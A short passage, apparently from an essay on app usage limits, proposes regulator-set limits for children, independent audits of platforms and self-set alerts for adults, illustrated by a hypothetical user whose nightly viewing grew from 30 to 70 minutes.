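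Regulators could set the limits for children, and independent researchers could check whether a platform keeps to them. Adults could set many of their own. When Ben signed up in January, the app could have asked whether he wanted a message if his nightly viewing grew by more than half an hour. He would have got the message in May, when he was watching for 70 minutes a night and could probably still remember thinking that 30 was plenty.
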